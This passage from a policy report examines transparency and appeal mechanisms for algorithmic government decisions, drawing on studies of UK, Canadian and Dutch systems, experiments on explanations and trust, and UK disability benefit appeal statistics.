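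The government published the first version of its recording standard that November. Like the participants' design, the standard now has two tiers, but it puts both on a website, while the participants wanted the first tier sent to the people affected. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) lists a March 2026 evaluation on its roadmap, to assess how well the published records increase public understanding and trust. The roadmap contains no results, and neither does *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the standard. GDS describes the evaluation as an analysis of published records. That could show whether the records are clear, but to measure trust GDS would also need to ask people who had read them.

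### Canadian visa applicants and the reasons for refusal

People who want to understand a decision may ask each other instead. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared official documents about a Canadian visa system with applicants' posts on Reddit. The system, which is separate from Chinook, sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. It uses a decision tree, a learned model that divides cases through a series of simple tests. It can find an applicant eligible without an officer, but an officer still checks whether that person is admissible to Canada. Only officers can refuse applications, and they do not see the system's analysis.

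The immigration department published its answers to 106 questions about the system's risks and precautions, along with a review by the National Research Council that praised the decision tree for its transparency. But only nine of the 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer, and the department gave little detail on how the system separates simple applications from complex ones.

The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums, about 5 percent of them in groups specific to temporary visas. Applicants rarely mentioned the algorithm. They wanted to know why an officer had refused them and how long they would have to wait. One poster's friend needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, but an officer refused him, partly because his finances were "insufficient". The poster asked whether 1,500 dollars was too little.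 In such discussions, other users suggested adding proof of property or a letter from an employer.

Reddit users are not a representative sample, and the posts do not show whether the sorting system affected any particular applicant. But they suggest a better description of the model would have answered few of these questions. The man in transit, for example, needed to know how much money an officer would accept. Advice from strangers is a poor substitute for an official answer, especially for someone with unusual circumstances. Das and colleagues also warn that applicants who tailor their documents to criteria they imagine could give officers more to verify and lengthen the wait for others.

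The system has a more direct effect on waiting times, because it speeds up the simple cases and leaves the complex ones with officers. One user reported that the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth. Officers had previously refused them a visa. The department rated the system's impact as moderate and reversible, but a visa that arrived after the birth would come too late for the help she needed. Applicants also have no refusal to challenge while they are still waiting.

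### A Dutch register entry in expert hands

If the people affected seldom read registers, ombudsmen and campaign groups might read them on their behalf. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such readers could learn from one entry in a Dutch city's register. The entry describes Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers determine who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies legal rules that people have written into it and uses no machine learning. The researchers studied the entry with four people who worked for the city, two who worked for a municipal ombudsman and two who worked for civil society organisations. None took part as a welfare claimant.

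Six of the eight joined workshops where they added missing people, organisations and procedures to a map of the system. The city states in the register that a caseworker makes the final decision. One participant pointed out that a reader cannot tell under what conditions the caseworker decides, for example whether caseworkers have enough time to disagree with Avola.

The entry was just as unclear about the complaints procedure. The researchers learned in an interview that the city passes a complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. The caseworker can probably change the outcome, but also made the decision the claimant disputes.

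The city discloses that it has assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights, but not what it found. The researchers obtained the assessment and saw no evidence of a violation, but they also saw no error rate. When asked how they measured errors, officials had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a count, ten complaints about the same faulty rule could look like ten unrelated cases. De Troya and colleagues describe this as a possible failure, not one they observed.

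The ombudsman's staff contributed least to the maps. One of them said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power", and that ombudsmen care more about what happens to the citizen than about how the system works. The study was small and covered one entry, but its participants knew far more about public administration than most claimants do and still finished with more questions than answers.

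### Explanations, trust and spotting mistakes

A notice that explains the decision seems more promising than a register entry. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports experiments that tested access to an algorithm separately from an explanation of its decision, using one scenario about a denied visa and another about suspected welfare fraud. Explanation affected trust more than access did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the official who made the decision, though the results differed between the two scenarios.

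Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, repeated the original study in China. They confirmed that explanations increase trust but found that access mattered too. The effects were larger when officials had more discretion.

Trust is a doubtful measure of success, because a claimant who trusts a wrong refusal will probably not appeal. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explanations of any kind increased trust. They suggest that people may respond to the government's effort, regardless of what the explanation says. If so, an office could gain trust with explanations that don't help people find mistakes.

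The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, tested whether explanations help people find mistakes in an algorithm's credit decisions. In the experiment, reported in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), 8,860 adults saw five invented credit applications and were paid for judging correctly whether to accept or challenge each decision. Two decisions were right. In the other three, the algorithm had used wrong data, relied too much on one fact, or ignored a relevant one.

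Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm. Another gave only the facts that had mattered, a third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule. Participants who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident judging its decisions but were, on average, worse at it.

The simple list of data worked best on average. It helped people notice that the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but it made them worse at spotting wrong data, perhaps because they had more entries to check. The researchers also suspect that seeing a rule can distract people from asking whether it is a good one. One example rule accepted anyone with no recent debt collections or late payments. A reader can easily confirm that the lender followed it, but may then forget to ask whether income should have counted.

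Benefits offices should be careful about applying the result, since the experiment concerned lending and participants were judging someone else's invented finances. The experiment does suggest that offices should test their notices on people before sending them.

The experiment cannot show whether declaring a system's role helps, because in every version of the message the lender wrote that the tool "doesn't make decisions on its own" (FCA, *Annex. Credit where credit is due*, 2025). The lender also told people in every version that they could challenge the decision if they gave a valid reason. Participants therefore only had to choose that route, without completing a form or waiting months.

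### Challenges to disability benefit decisions

Figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of disability, show what happens when objecting takes more effort. DWP makes PIP decisions using advice from health professionals, so the figures do not measure AI errors. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must ask DWP to reconsider it before appealing to a tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made between October 2020 and September 2025 through both stages.

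| | First decisions on a claim | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.5 million | 2.4 million |
| Decisions that gave or continued an award | 54% | 93% |
| Reconsiderations requested, as a share of decisions | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 17% | 30% |
| Completed reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 33% | 36% |
| Appeals in which DWP gave way before the hearing | 20% | 47% |
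| Tribunal hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
| All decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

The third row shows shares of all decisions, including awards, because someone who receives PIP can still dispute the amount. About 1.6 million of the first decisions were refusals, and claimants requested about 700,000 reconsiderations. Even if every request had come from someone who was refused, more than half of the refusals would have gone unchallenged.

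Many people also stop after the first stage. Reconsideration left the award unchanged in 83 percent of completed cases, but only 33 percent of completed cases led to an appeal. So at least 60 percent of the people whose award stayed the same did not appeal. Some probably accepted that DWP was right, and others may have been too ill or discouraged to continue.

The wait may discourage people too. In January 2026 the median time for a new claim was 20 weeks, and the median reconsideration took 79 days, up from 23 days in November 2022. Someone who waited that long at both stages would spend about seven months before they could appeal, and would then wait for a hearing.

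The table also excludes everyone whom DWP refused before an assessment, including people who did not return a form in time. DWP refuses those claims automatically under a fixed rule, much as MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, although DWP does not accuse the claimants of fraud. In July 2021 many of these people asked for reconsideration, and the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose sharply.

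The success rate depends on how the reviewer works as well as on how good the first decision was. In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants during reconsideration, where appropriate, to collect more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent that January to 39 percent in December. Other things may have changed during the year, but we would expect such a rise if reviewers had found facts missing from the file. An appeal that excludes new evidence, like the one for South Africa's grant, could have a low success rate even if many refusals were wrong.

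### What appeals leave unknown

Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims. Claimants appeal 5 percent of the refusals, or 500, and win half of those appeals. The office corrects 250 errors, but the number of errors among the 9,500 refusals that nobody appealed is unknown.

The appeal figures alone are compatible with no errors among the 9,500 unappealed decisions or with thousands. The error rate may be lower than the one-half found on appeal, because a claimant with a payslip that proves the office wrong has more reason to appeal than one who knows that her income was over the limit. But someone who cannot understand the letter, or is too ill to answer it, may have an equally strong case and never appeal.

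The same caution applies to PIP. The figures do not support applying the tribunal's 65 percent to all 1.6 million refusals, which would imply that about a million were wrong. The 3 percent in the last row also does not show that 97 percent of decisions were right, because a tribunal never looked at most of them. The two percentages can be far apart: in reviews of existing awards, for example, claimants won 80 percent of tribunal hearings, but those hearings overturned only 1 percent of all review decisions.

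The office could estimate how many errors went uncorrected by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it reviews 400 of the 9,500 and finds that 40, or 10 percent, were wrong. It would then estimate 950 uncorrected errors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 670 to 1,230. Adding the 250 errors corrected on appeal gives a total of about 1,200, so appeals corrected only about a fifth of the errors.

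The office has to choose the sample at random, because choosing files that looked doubtful would make it overestimate the errors. The reviewers should not have worked on the original decisions. They should contact the claimants and accept new evidence, because a reviewer who only rereads the file will repeat the mistake if the file is wrong. Some claimants will not reply, perhaps because they moved after losing the money. The office should report these cases separately and not assume it was right to refuse their claims.

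At two hours a case, the 400 reviews would take one official about 100 working days. The office would owe money to the 40 people it had wrongly refused. If their cases shared a cause, such as a face matcher that failed on old photographs, the office could search the remaining 9,100 files for the same fault.
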